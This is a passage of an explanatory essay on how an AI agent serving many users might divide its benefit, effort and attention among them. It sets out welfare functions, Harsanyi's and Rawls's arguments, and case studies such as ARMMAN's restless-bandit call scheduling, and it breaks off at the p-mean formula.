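# How one AI agent should divide its benefits, effort and attention among many users

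## One agent, many users, and what there is to divide

An AI agent that serves many people has to divide what it can do among them. The agent may be an assistant that an office shares, a system that recommends schools, or a program that decides whom a health worker should phone. Its users want different things, it cannot do everything they want, and it keeps making choices for months or years. Most of the candidate rules come from economists' work on welfare. The mathematics for making a long series of choices comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Reinforcement learning ordinarily gives the agent one number to maximise, but an agent with many users has one for each user, and someone has to decide how to combine them.

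### Three agents and what they ration

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes an assistant for teams on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Each channel has one Claude that works with everyone in it. Any member can give it a task, and it can also raise matters unprompted. The scarce resource is money, which is spent on tokens, the fragments of words by which AI companies measure use. According to Anthropic's help page *What is Claude Tag?*, an organisation has a hard cap on total spending and a limit for each channel. The assistant declines work that would exceed a limit, and the person it turns away can ask an administrator for more. A team member may go without a finished report or a repaired piece of code if a colleague's long job has already used up the channel's money. OpenAI offers comparable agents that teams can share in ChatGPT or Slack.

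Users of a recommender can compete too, though less visibly. Eighth-graders in New York City choose among more than 900 high-school programmes by submitting a ranked list, and a central algorithm matches each student to one. Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, built a system that suggests nearby, high-performing programmes to students who are likely to get in. Because seats are scarce, a good suggestion can win a student a place she would never have applied for, but a bad one ends in rejection. The researchers first simulated suggesting every suitable programme to every eligible student. So many simulated students applied to the same programmes that acceptance rates fell steeply, even among students whose chances the city had put at 99 per cent or better. Students with the fewest good programmes nearby fared worst. The researchers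 therefore capped how many students received each suggestion. In a randomised trial, 16.4 per cent of the 444 students who got suggestions applied to a suggested programme, while 10.5 per cent of the 822 in the comparison group applied to one that the system would have suggested to them. The shares who won a place at such a programme were 5.6 and 3.3 per cent, a difference that chance might still explain (p = 0.071). No suggested programme rejected any of the students who received the suggestions.

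Most recommenders suggest films, songs or news, which do not run out when many people choose them. Users differ instead in how well the system works for them. Rampisela (2026), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, writes that fairness towards users typically means that recommendations are equally effective for everybody, for instance for people of different ages.

The third agent, SAHELI, chooses which women health workers phone each week for ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit. ARMMAN sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers, and roughly 22 per cent of them drop out within three months. A live call from a health worker can keep a woman in the programme, but *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (2025) puts enrolment at 200,000 at any one time and staff capacity at 1,000 live calls a week, so calling everyone once would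 take nearly four years. Women who aren't chosen still get the automated messages. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) report in *Decisions and Deployment* that mothers the system picked and health workers called had an average score of 0.306 when interviewers later asked whether they were still taking calcium pills, against 0.244 for similar mothers who got no call.

Some users can be compensated later for being neglected, and others can't. A team assistant that neglected someone on Monday can give him more help on Thursday, but at ARMMAN's scale a mother gets at most one live call, and there is no later round in which to even things out.

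### Benefit, effort and attention

A "fair share" of an agent can mean a share of its benefit, effort or attention, and an agent can divide one of these evenly and another very unevenly. *Benefit* is how well off the agent's action leaves a user, expressed as a number; economists call it utility. *Effort* is the computing and time the agent spends on a user, and a user's part of the total is a *service share*. *Attention* is about whose request the agent takes up, and when.

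Effort is the easiest to measure. Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, study AI agents that run on the same machines. They calculate each job's slowdown, which is the time it takes on the shared machines, including waiting, divided by the time it would take alone. A job that needs ten minutes alone and takes thirty has a slowdown of 3. They prefer time to token counts because the computation needed to process a token varies, for example with the length of the text before it. Because every job slows down on a crowded machine, they also correct for load by comparing the service a job got with an equal split of the machines among the jobs present. They found that some techniques that raise the machines' total output, such as keeping one job's intermediate results in memory for its next step, can leave other jobs waiting a very long time.

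Equal effort need not bring equal benefit. Suppose an assistant can try a question several times and one right answer is enough. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, then $k$ independent tries solve the question with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

An agent has twelve tries to divide among three users, whose questions have success rates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.01 per try. If each user gets four tries, their chances of an answer are 99.99, 76 and 4 per cent. A fifth try on a question with success rate $p$ adds $p(1-p)^4$ to its chance of being solved, which is almost nothing for the easy question, about 7 percentage points for the middle one and about 1 point for the hard one. If the aim is to solve as many questions as possible, the best split is 2, 10 and 0. This raises the expected number of solved questions from 1.80 to 1.96, but the user with the hard question gets no tries.

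Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, uses this formula to show that, in general, the way to solve the most questions is to favour those of intermediate difficulty and abandon those that are hopeless at the given budget. Zuo and Zhu (2025), in *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute*, also aim for the most correct answers from a fixed budget, and their method beat an even split by up to 11 percentage points on a set of mathematics problems. Where some problems were beyond the model, the method learned to use less compute on them. Both papers work with benchmark problems, which don't belong to anyone, but an agent that divided its effort this way among users' questions would give up on the people whose questions it judged hopeless.

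Attention matters most where the agent chooses when to act. In ChatGPT's group chats, according to OpenAI, the model decided when to respond and when to stay quiet, and each response counted against the usage limit of the person it answered. (The feature was a pilot, and OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* says it would begin to be wound down in July 2026.) An assistant in such a setting first has to work out who is speaking and to whom. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of the research, discusses this difficulty together with the question of when to take a turn. The right moment may also differ from person to person. In the study behind *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), 89 people chatted in groups of two to four and afterwards wrote messages that might have helped. Each member then chose the best turn for every message, or marked the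 message as better left out. Participants could look at one another's choices and reconsider, and they kept their original turn in 85 per cent of the judgments they revisited. A reply that takes the agent almost no effort, such as a second of computing, still interrupts everyone in the room.

### Policies and returns

The standard model of an agent that makes repeated choices is a Markov decision process. A *state* summarizes the situation at one moment; for the team assistant, it might be the open requests and the money left. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as starting on user 2's request. Each action leads to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. It also brings a *reward*, a number for how good the immediate result is. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing its next action from what it has observed.

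With several users only the reward has to change. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, give each person whom the decisions affect a separate reward function, so that every step produces a list. Starting on user 2's request might bring (0, 4, 0). User $i$'s *return* is the total over the whole course of interaction,

$$G_i=\sum_{t}\gamma^{\,t-1}r_{i,t},$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is the benefit that user $i$ receives at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that can make later benefits count for less. With $\gamma$ = 0.9, a benefit of 4 now and another 4 at the next step make a return of 7.6. Each policy thus comes with a list of returns, one per user (averages, if chance plays a part), and to choose a policy is to choose among lists.

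A policy can choose actions from the present state alone or also take the past into account. An agent maximising a single return needs only the present state, because at least one best policy ignores the past. An agent that must be fair to several users may need the past too. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that buys groceries for a household whose members disagree about dessert. What it should buy today depends partly on who got their favourite last week, even if the shop looks exactly the same.

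### Welfare functions

Economists compare lists of users' benefits with a *welfare function*, a formula that turns each list into one score. The score could be, for example, the sum of the benefits, their product, or the lowest benefit on the list. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest score.

Economists expect a welfare function to meet a few requirements. As Fan and colleagues define them, *monotonicity* means that the score rises whenever someone gains and nobody loses, and *symmetry* means that the score stays the same when users swap places, so (12, 8, 1) scores the same as (1, 12, 8). *Pareto optimality* is a property of outcomes, and a list has it if no other available list is better for someone and worse for nobody. A welfare function meets this requirement if its highest-scoring list is always Pareto optimal. Monotonicity guarantees this, because a list that was better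 for someone and worse for nobody would score higher. Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a definition of fairness should require efficiency because a rule could otherwise rate giving everybody nothing as highly as giving everybody something.

Unlike the requirements above, the *transfer principle*, which goes back to the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, favours an even list over an uneven one. It requires the score to rise when benefit moves from a better-off to a worse-off user without reversing their order. For example, moving one unit from user 1 to user 2 turns (12, 8, 1) into (11, 9, 1). The product rises from 96 to 99, as required. The sum fails the test because it stays at 21. The minimum fails too, because it depends only on the worst-off user and so stays at 1. It also breaks monotonicity as defined above, since raising user 1 from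 12 to 13 leaves it unchanged. The usual repair is to settle ties by the next-lowest benefit, and so on up the list. The product's weakness is that if any user has nothing, the score is zero whatever the others get.

Symmetry is open to dispute in a different way. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a shared assistant's aim as a weighted sum of its users' benefits. The weights are set externally, and rules of precedence are added so that, for example, a chief executive's instruction can override an engineer's. A symmetric function rules out both unequal weights and such precedence. Whether the weights violate fairness or are part of it depends on how good the claim behind them is, which can't be settled mathematically.

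### Policies A, B and C

The following example and its numbers are invented. An agent serves three users and can follow one of three policies. The returns are certain, and a unit of return means the same amount of benefit for every user.

| Policy | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Sum | Product | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8 | 1 | **21** | 96 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 3 | 18 | **162** | 3 |
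| C | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 | 100 | **4** |

A has the largest sum, B has the largest product, and C gives the worst-off user the most. The basic requirements do not determine which policy to choose. All three are Pareto optimal, because any switch between them makes somebody worse off. The transfer principle does not apply, because it covers only transfers that leave the total unchanged, and these reduce it. In the move from A to B, users 1 and 2 lose five units between them and user 3 gains two. In the move from B to C, users 1 and 2 lose another five and user 3 gains one.

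The real disagreement is over how much loss to accept for the sake of someone worse off, and even functions that meet every requirement above (for positive returns) can rank the policies differently. Adding the square roots of the returns puts A narrowly first, with 7.29 to B's 7.18. Multiplying the returns puts B first. Adding $1/x^2$ for each return $x$ and preferring the smallest total gives very low returns heavy weight and puts C first, with 0.1425 to B's 0.1512. Someone can therefore fully accept the transfer principle and still choose the policy that leaves user 3 with 1.

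There are five competing views on cases like this one. People who want the greatest total benefit would choose A. Those who give priority to the worst-off would choose C, at least if they follow maximin, the rule that maximises the lowest return. Those who want the largest product of the users' returns would choose B. This product is called the Nash product, after the mathematician John Nash, who worked on bargaining. Others would divide service instead of benefit, either equally or according to users' claims, and the table doesn't give the figures they would need. Others compare groups. If users 1 and 2 belong to one group and user 3 to another, the gap between the groups' average returns is 9 under A, 4.5 under B and 1 under C. Some questions arise under all five views: over what period to judge fairness, whether equal chances are enough when results are unequal, who should get worse results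 while the agent is still learning what works, whether small gaps between users grow by themselves, and how to measure gaps.

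## The case for the greatest total benefit

People who want an agent to produce the greatest total benefit hold that a unit of benefit is worth the same whoever receives it. They think the agent should add up its users' benefits and follow the policy with the largest sum. Philosophers call this view utilitarianism, and its supporters consider it a form of equal treatment because no user's benefit counts for more than another's. The economist John Harsanyi was its best-known modern defender. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of someone with a spare concert ticket, who decides which friend should have it partly by asking who would enjoy the concert most.

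To answer that question, we compare how much each friend would gain from the ticket. It doesn't matter which friend is happier to begin with. To apply maximin, by contrast, we have to know who is worst off, but not how much anyone would gain. Harsanyi accepted that people often misjudge one another's gains, especially across cultures, but saw no reason to call such judgments meaningless.

### Harsanyi's two arguments

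Harsanyi published his main argument in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Earlier utilitarians had mostly assumed that benefits should be added, but in his aggregation theorem he derived this from premises about risk. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) restate the theorem in terms of what is good for people in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*.

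The first premise is that each person's good follows expected utility theory. Each outcome has a numerical utility for that person, and a risky prospect is worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The second premise is that the ranking of prospects by how good they are overall, all things considered, follows the same theory. The third, *ex-ante Pareto*, is that a prospect that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone. The conclusion is that a prospect's overall value is a weighted sum of its utilities for the people involved.

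The proof is short for two users. Let each user's utility run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and let $W(a,b)$ be the overall value of giving them $a$ and $b$, with $W(0,0)=0$. Now compare two ways of using a coin. With a shared toss, heads gives both users their benefits and tails gives both nothing. With a divided toss, heads gives user 1 her benefit and user 2 nothing, and tails does the reverse. Either way each user has a half chance of her own benefit, so by ex-ante Pareto the tosses are equally good:

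$$\tfrac12 W(a,b)+\tfrac12 W(0,0)=\tfrac12 W(a,0)+\tfrac12 W(0,b).$$

It follows that $W(a,b)=W(a,0)+W(0,b)$. A utility of $a$ means, by definition, that user 1 would do equally well with a chance $a$ of her best outcome and otherwise her worst. Hence $W(a,0)=a\,W(1,0)$, and likewise for user 2. Writing $w_1$ for $W(1,0)$ and $w_2$ for $W(0,1)$ gives

$$W(a,b)=w_1a+w_2b.$$

Someone who thinks unequal results are bad in themselves will deny that the two coin tosses are equally good. When the benefits are equal, the shared toss always gives the users equal results, while the divided toss always leaves one with something and the other with nothing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several philosophers who accept the Pareto premise when outcomes are certain but reject it when they are risky.

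The theorem also does not determine the weights. To make them equal, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which an outcome stays equally good when the people in it swap levels of well-being. But that principle makes sense only if one person's well-being can be compared with another's, and the theorem does not provide a way to compare them.

Another problem, raised by the economist Amartya Sen, is that the theorem's utilities describe how good various risks are for a person and need not be proportional to well-being. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. The utilities of two users with 5 units of well-being each then add up to 4.47, while those of users with 10 and 0 add up to 3.16, although total well-being is 10 in both cases. Adding utilities would then favour the worse-off, a view called prioritarianism. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen, but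 they think the theorem still establishes an important link between attitudes to risk and attitudes to inequality. If a sure 5 is better for a person than an even gamble between 10 and 0, then 5 each is better than 10 for one user and 0 for the other. Adding utilities is equivalent to adding well-being only if every gamble is exactly as good for a person as getting its average well-being for sure.

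Some philosophers think this gap does little harm, because well-being has no natural unit and the utilities can supply one. Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, concludes that if well-being is understood this way, Harsanyi went as far towards defending utilitarianism as anyone could coherently ask. The philosopher John Broome, whom Mongin (1994) quotes with approval, was more guarded. He said that no formal argument could be expected to establish a moral theory, and that this one doesn't. The gap matters to a designer because the theorem supports adding only numbers that already reflect how users weigh risks, not whatever is easy to record, such as minutes of use.

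Harsanyi's other argument asks what an impartial person would choose. An observer has to pick a policy before knowing which of the $n$ users she will be, with an equal chance of being each and of taking on that user's tastes and circumstances. If she follows expected utility theory, she maximises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}U_i,$$

where $U_i$ is user $i$'s utility. With a fixed number of users, the largest average is also the largest sum. If the returns in the earlier table are utilities, she expects 7 from policy A, 6 from B and 4.67 from C, and chooses A. If they measure well-being and she is cautious about risk, she might prefer B or C, so Sen's problem arises here too.

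### When diminishing returns help

A utilitarian can have reasons to share things evenly without valuing equality. The economists Francis Edgeworth and Arthur Pigou argued that an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one, so taxing the rich to help the poor raises the total benefit. According to *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, a critical account, the economist Lionel Robbins replied that this argument compares different people's utilities and so rests on an ethical judgment.

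The same reasoning applies to an agent's time. Suppose $x$ hours of help give a user a benefit of $\sqrt{x}$. If two such users share eight hours equally, each gets a benefit of 2, for a total of 4. Giving all eight hours to one user produces only 2.83. Moving an hour from one user to another raises the total whenever the second user would gain more from it than the first would lose, so identical users end up with equal shares.

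When users benefit at different rates, maximizing the total benefit can require an unequal split. Suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between two users, and $x$ hours of its time gives one a benefit of $3\sqrt{x}$ and the other $\sqrt{x}$. The total is largest when an extra minute would add the same benefit for either user. This happens when the first gets nine hours and the second gets one, for benefits of 9 and 1. An even split would give them 6.7 and 2.2, for a total of 8.9 instead of 10. The user who would benefit less from the same number of hours therefore also gets fewer hours.

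Some work has increasing returns, at least for a while, because half a report may be useless. If benefit grows as $x^2$, spending eight hours on one user yields 64, while splitting them evenly between two users yields 32, so the agent should concentrate on one user even if the two are identical. Diminishing returns also apply only to the things an agent hands out, such as time or money. When benefit itself is being added up, a given total counts the same however it is divided among users.

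### One reward per step

Engineers have a reason of their own to like the sum. Adding up the users' returns gives the same result as adding their rewards at each step and then accumulating the totals:

$$\sum_i G_i=\sum_i\sum_t\gamma^{\,t-1}r_{i,t}=\sum_t\gamma^{\,t-1}\Big(\sum_i r_{i,t}\Big).$$

The expression in brackets is a single reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies and the agent can ignore who benefited in the past. The product of users' returns can't be split into per-step rewards this way. If user 1 receives 1 at the first step and user 2 receives 1 at the next, the product of their returns is 1, but the product of their rewards is 0 at both steps.

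When users are interchangeable, meaning that their circumstances and responses follow the same pattern, maximising the sum can also be fair by other standards. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, prove this for a broad class of welfare functions that includes maximin. An agent can take the policy with the largest sum and assign users to its roles at random. Each user's expected return is then the average, and no policy can raise that for all users at once. The guarantee covers only expected returns, so some users may still get a poor role. It also fails when users differ, as they do in the best-documented deployment of a sum-maximising agent.

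### Calls to mothers in India

SAHELI, the system that chose which Indian mothers health workers should phone, treats the choice as a *restless bandit* problem. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent repeatedly chooses which of several "arms" to pull. Here each woman is an arm and a call is a pull. The bandit is restless because a woman's state can change even when no one calls her.

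*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) classes each woman as engaging or not engaging in a given week. She is engaging if she listens to at least one automated message for more than 30 seconds. Her chance of engaging next week depends on her present state and on whether she gets a call. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each woman who engages in a week, so it maximises the total number of weeks of engagement across all the women, with later weeks counting somewhat less.

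A group of 7,668 women has $2^{7668}$ possible combinations of states, far too many for exact planning. The mathematician Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut in 1988. It supposes that the agent receives a subsidy whenever it doesn't call a woman. Her *Whittle index* is the subsidy at which calling her and not calling her are equally good, counting the effects on later weeks. The index measures what the agent would gain by calling her now. Each week the agent calculates every woman's index separately and calls the women with the highest indices.

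The index has a simple formula if calls help only women who have stopped listening. Suppose such a woman starts again next week with probability $p$ if nobody calls and $a$ if somebody does, and a woman who is listening continues with probability $q$. The index of a woman who has stopped is

$$\frac{\gamma(a-p)}{1-\gamma(q-p)}.$$

The numerator is the call's effect on next week, discounted by $\gamma$, and dividing by the denominator adds its effect on later weeks. Suppose $\gamma$ and $q$ are both 0.9. If a call would raise a woman's chance of resuming from 0.1 to 0.5, her index is 1.29. If it would raise her chance from 0.1 to 0.4, her index is 0.96. If it would raise her chance from 0.6 to 0.9, her index is only 0.37, because she would probably have resumed soon anyway.

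Nobody knows these probabilities for a new participant. Mate and colleagues sorted 4,238 past participants into 40 clusters according to how their listening changed in weeks without calls. They trained a model to place new women in a cluster from details such as age, education, income and who owns the phone. Women in the same cluster and state have the same index, so the agent ranks each woman using what it has learned about similar women.

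The trial began in April 2021 and ran for seven weeks. The researchers randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups. In the first, health workers used the Whittle index to decide whom to call. In the second, health workers made the same number of calls, about 225 a week, in order of enrolment. Women in the third group got no calls unless they asked for one. To measure the decline in listening, the researchers counted how many fewer women were engaged each week than at the start, then added up the weekly counts. The total was 1,944 woman-weeks in the third group. Calling by index prevented 622 of these, and calling in order of enrolment prevented 101.

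The index thus reduced the decline by 32.0 per cent compared with no extra calls (p = 0.044) and by 28.3 per cent compared with enrolment order (p = 0.098). The second comparison is more relevant to how to divide calls, but it is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Calling in enrolment order had no detectable effect (p = 0.740). One likely reason is that 36 per cent of its first-week calls went to women who were still listening, whereas none of the index's did. That week the index selected women from only four clusters, while enrolment order selected from 20.

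SAHELI then went into regular use. *Increasing Impact of Mobile Health Programs* put its reach at about 100,000 women, with a million expected by the end of 2023. It had reached 350,000 by 2024, according to *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025). That paper's trial, with 34,453 women, compared those who answered a call with similar women whom the system would have picked but who were not called. Listening rose by 3.6 per cent among the women who answered and fell by 8.5 per cent among those who were not called.

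The effects on health were less clear. Dasgupta and colleagues list scores on 22 survey questions for the first two of three cohorts. Two of the scores differ at the 5 per cent level, where chance alone would produce about one. The third cohort showed no significant difference. The researchers suggest that these women already listened a good deal, so more listening taught them little. If they are right, listening has diminishing returns, which a reward of 1 for every engaging week does not reflect. An agent that maximised what mothers learned might give more of its calls to the mothers who listen least.

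The deployment appears to be over. Verma and colleagues date the project to 2020–2025. SAHELI served the phone programme mMitra, and ARMMAN's *Q2 FY 2025 2026 Impact Report* (2025) describes the women in that programme as reached "in previous years". Google's *Making every call count* mentions plans to bring AI to Kilkari, a far larger government programme, but ARMMAN's *KILKARI* records that ARMMAN ran it only until July 2026.

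### People who never get a call

Killian, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, object that someone who would benefit from help, but slightly less than others, may never receive any. The woman with an index of 0.96 would never be called if there were always enough women at 1.29 to use up the week's calls. Herlihy, Prins and colleagues (2021), in *Planning to Fairly Allocate*, report that in simulations the Whittle index tends to give every intervention to a small part of the population. ARMMAN's limit of one call per woman prevented the same few from being called repeatedly, but it didn't guarantee anyone a first call. In the later trial, women who had answered no automated message in the previous four weeks weren't eligible, since their numbers might no longer work.

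Herlihy and colleagues guarantee everyone a chance. Their method gives person $i$ a fixed probability $p_i$ of help in each round, which can't fall below a floor $\ell$. If $f_i(p_i)$ is the share of time that person then spends in the good state in the long run, and $k$ is the number of people the agent can help per round, the method solves

$$\max\sum_i f_i(p_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i\le k,\qquad p_i\ge\ell.$$

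The agent still maximises a sum, but only among policies that give each person at least a minimum probability of being picked (the floor). A lottery with the resulting probabilities then picks exactly $k$ people in each round. The division above the floor can still be very uneven. Among people whose $f_i$ shows increasing returns, at most one gets a probability between the floor and the ceiling, and the rest are at one or the other.

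In simulations with 100 people, 20 interventions per round and 180 rounds, a guaranteed minimum of 0.056 interventions per person per round, or about ten over the whole run, kept 88.7 per cent of the Whittle index's improvement over no help. A minimum of 0.1 kept 80.8 per cent, and taking strict turns kept 57.0 per cent. Part of the loss arose because the method that guarantees these minimums ignores people's current states. Even with no minimum, it kept only 97.4 per cent. A simpler rule, which follows the index but reserves some interventions for people still waiting for their turn, kept 90.8 per cent at the lower minimum and also spread help more evenly.

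Killian and colleagues want to even out results instead of chances. Their method divides the calls among groups of people to maximise either the lowest group result or the product of the groups' results. In one of their examples, two units of help are available, and a group that receives $b$ units has a result of $2b+1$ if it is the first group and $4(b+1)$ if it is the second. Giving both units to the second group, which gains more from each unit, produces the largest sum, with results of 1 and 12. Maximising the lowest result (maximin) gives both units to the first group, for results of 5 and 4. Maximising the product gives each group one unit, for results of 3 and 8.

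In a simulation of a maternal health programme, these methods lowered the total benefit by at most 15 per cent and made group results two to four times more equal on the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. But within each group, the calls still go to the people with the highest Whittle index, so an individual can be passed over permanently even if her group does well. Results also depend on which groups the designer picks. ARMMAN does not record caste or religion, and *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) reports checks for unfairness using education and income. The losses in total benefit all come from simulations, and no field trial has compared a fairness guarantee with the plain index.

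A utilitarian can reply that when a guaranteed call goes to a woman it won't help, another woman stops listening who would have continued if called. That other woman is probably poor too, since Verma and colleagues report that about 90 per cent of the participants live below the World Bank's international poverty line. A low index also doesn't always mean that someone in need is neglected, because many women with a low index would start listening again on their own. Harsanyi's argument from impartial choice also supports the policy that keeps the most women listening, because each participant would have had reason to prefer it before knowing which kind of woman she was.

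This reply depends on the predictions being accurate. For example, if the model underestimates how much a call would help women with little schooling, the agent passes them over and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. A utilitarian has reason to fix that, because the error also lowers the total benefit. Where the predictions are right, the reply is strong for women whom a call would hardly help, but much weaker for the woman with an index of 0.96, because a call would do her three-quarters as much good as it does the women ahead of her. For a utilitarian, that is a reason to pay for more calls, but not to give her one of the calls already available.

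## The case for priority to the worst-off users

A utilitarian with one call to give would choose the woman with an index of 1.29 over the woman with 0.96, because she would gain more from it. Suppose, though, that the woman with the lower index is far worse off, perhaps poorer or in worse health. Many people would see that as a reason to call her first. If a benefit to her counts 1.35 times as much as an equal benefit to the other woman, she should get the call. People who give priority to the worst-off agree that benefits to them should count for more, but disagree about how much more. At the extreme, the extra weight is infinite, and no gain to a better-off user can make up for even a small loss to the worst-off user.

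### Rawls's argument and Parfit's

The philosopher John Rawls defended the extreme version in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position or talents they would have in it. Harsanyi's observer, facing the same choice, assumes an equal chance of being anyone and maximises average utility. Rawls thought that people with their whole lives at stake and no sound basis for probabilities would instead follow the maximin rule, which selects the society whose worst position is best. The economist Kenneth Arrow replied in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973) that Harsanyi's utilities already reflect people's dislike of risk, and that it remains in dispute whether every uncertainty has a probability.

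Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argues against maximin with the example of someone choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that she can take only by flying there. Under maximin she must stay in New York however safe the plane is, because the worst outcome of going is death. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, had already written that maximin as a standard for dividing benefits and maximin as a rule for gambling are "two very different things", and offered reasons for the first that do not depend on the second.

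Rawls also appealed to Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and not only as means. He thought that if we pass over a badly-off person because someone else would gain more, we use the first as a means. Harsanyi replied that denying someone a resource that was never hers does not use her, and that if it did, maximin would use everybody else. Harsanyi seems right about this. Rawls's case rests mainly on how much people would have to lose, which limits how far it applies to an AI agent. Arrow notes that Rawls meant his principles for choosing social institutions, not for separate decisions about who gets what. Like an institution, an agent's policy governs a long series of decisions, but it rarely determines how a whole life goes. The argument is therefore stronger for a system that rations medical attention than for an office assistant.

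In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1995) describes a milder position, the Priority View, which holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He starts from Thomas Nagel's example of a parent with one healthy, happy child and one with a painful handicap. The family could move to the city, where the second child would get special treatment, or to the suburbs, where the first child would flourish. The first child would gain substantially more from the suburbs than the second would from the city. Nagel still thinks helping the second child is more urgent, though a large enough gain to the first could outweigh that.

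Parfit stipulates that a unit of benefit is the same size whoever receives it. The Priority View is therefore different from diminishing returns, which concern what an agent hands out, such as hours of help, rather than the benefit those hours bring. In Parfit's words, "utility has diminishing marginal moral importance". He leaves how fast this importance diminishes to judgement.

### Priority without equality

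The Priority View is easy to confuse with a belief in equality because both favour helping the worst-off, but their reasons differ. Under the Priority View, a benefit to a badly-off person matters more because she is badly off, whether or not anyone else is doing better. Parfit compares this to people at high altitudes, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

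The two views disagree when a gap closes and nobody gains. Suppose an agent following policy A, with returns of 12, 8 and 1, reduces its help to users 1 and 2 until everyone has 1. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must say that this is better in one respect, even if it is much worse overall. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection. In his harsher example, such a view implies that it would be in one way better to blind the sighted, even if this did nothing for the blind. Someone who holds the Priority View can say that the agent's change is worse in every respect. Maximin also does badly on this test, because it ranks the two outcomes equally despite the loss of 18 units.

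One egalitarian reply is that inequality is unjust when somebody brings it about, but not bad in itself. Parfit imagines a gust of wind that snatches goods from our hands and scatters them unequally; on some versions of this view, we have no duty to redistribute them equally. The view applies to the help an AI agent gives, because the agent distributes it, but it might not apply to differences that users bring with them. If a tutoring system gave every pupil equal help and left the weakest far behind, an egalitarian of this kind might not object, but someone who believes in priority for the worst-off would.

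The other reply is that comparisons matter. The philosopher Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, points out that some people feel guilt or shame at being better off than others. Under the Priority View, they have reason to regret that others fare badly, but no reason to regret their own position except that it isn't better still. This difference matters, but less so among users who never meet. Parfit considers a world in which half the people are at 100 and half at 200, and neither half knows that the other exists. Many of us would prefer everyone to be at 140, although the average is lower. We can explain this preference without objecting to inequality between strangers, because half of them are at 100 and could be better off. Most users of a large recommender are likewise unaware of one another.

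### Maximin, leximin, Gini welfare and p-means

Let $u_1,\dots,u_n$ be the users' returns, and let $u_{(1)}\le u_{(2)}\le\dots\le u_{(n)}$ be the same numbers sorted from lowest to highest. Maximin scores a policy by

$$\min_i u_i=u_{(1)}.$$

*Leximin* is maximin with ties settled by the next-lowest return, and so on up the list. Returns of 5, 5 and 4 therefore beat returns of 9, 4 and 4. Rawls preferred this version where ties matter. Unlike maximin, leximin is not indifferent to levelling down, but it still gives infinite priority to the worst-off. Weng (2019), in a short paper also titled *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, observes that leximin ranks a return of 1 for everyone above a return of 0 for one user and 100 for all the others, and calls this debatable.

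*Generalized Gini welfare*, which the economist John Weymark analysed in 1981, gives finite priority:

$$G_w(u)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}w_k\,u_{(k)},\qquad w_1>w_2>\dots>w_n>0.$$

The formula gives the largest weight to the lowest return. The weights attach to ranks rather than particular people, so a user with a special claim gets no extra weight for it. The result is close to the sum when the weights are nearly equal, and approaches leximin when each weight is vastly larger than the next. The formula satisfies the transfer principle and doesn't reward levelling down. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, lowering everyone's return in policy A to 1 cuts the score from 31 to 6.

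Those weights put A first among the three policies in the earlier example. Two other sets of weights fit the definition just as well, and one puts B first while the other puts C first.

| Weights on the lowest, middle and highest return | A (12, 8, 1) | B (9, 6, 3) | C (5, 5, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | **31** | 30 | 27 |
| 4, 2, 1 | 32 | **33** | 31 |
| 16, 4, 1 | 60 | 81 | **89** |

In the move from A to B, user 3 gains two units, user 2 loses two and user 1 loses three. With weights of 2 and 1 on the upper two ranks, the losses count for 7. The gain counts for 6 if the weight on the lowest rank is 3 and for 8 if it is 4, and the two policies tie if it is 3.5. Welfare economics can't settle which side of 3.5 is correct, so whoever sets the weights is making a moral choice.

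The *p-mean* has a single setting instead of a list of weights:

$$M_p(u)=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

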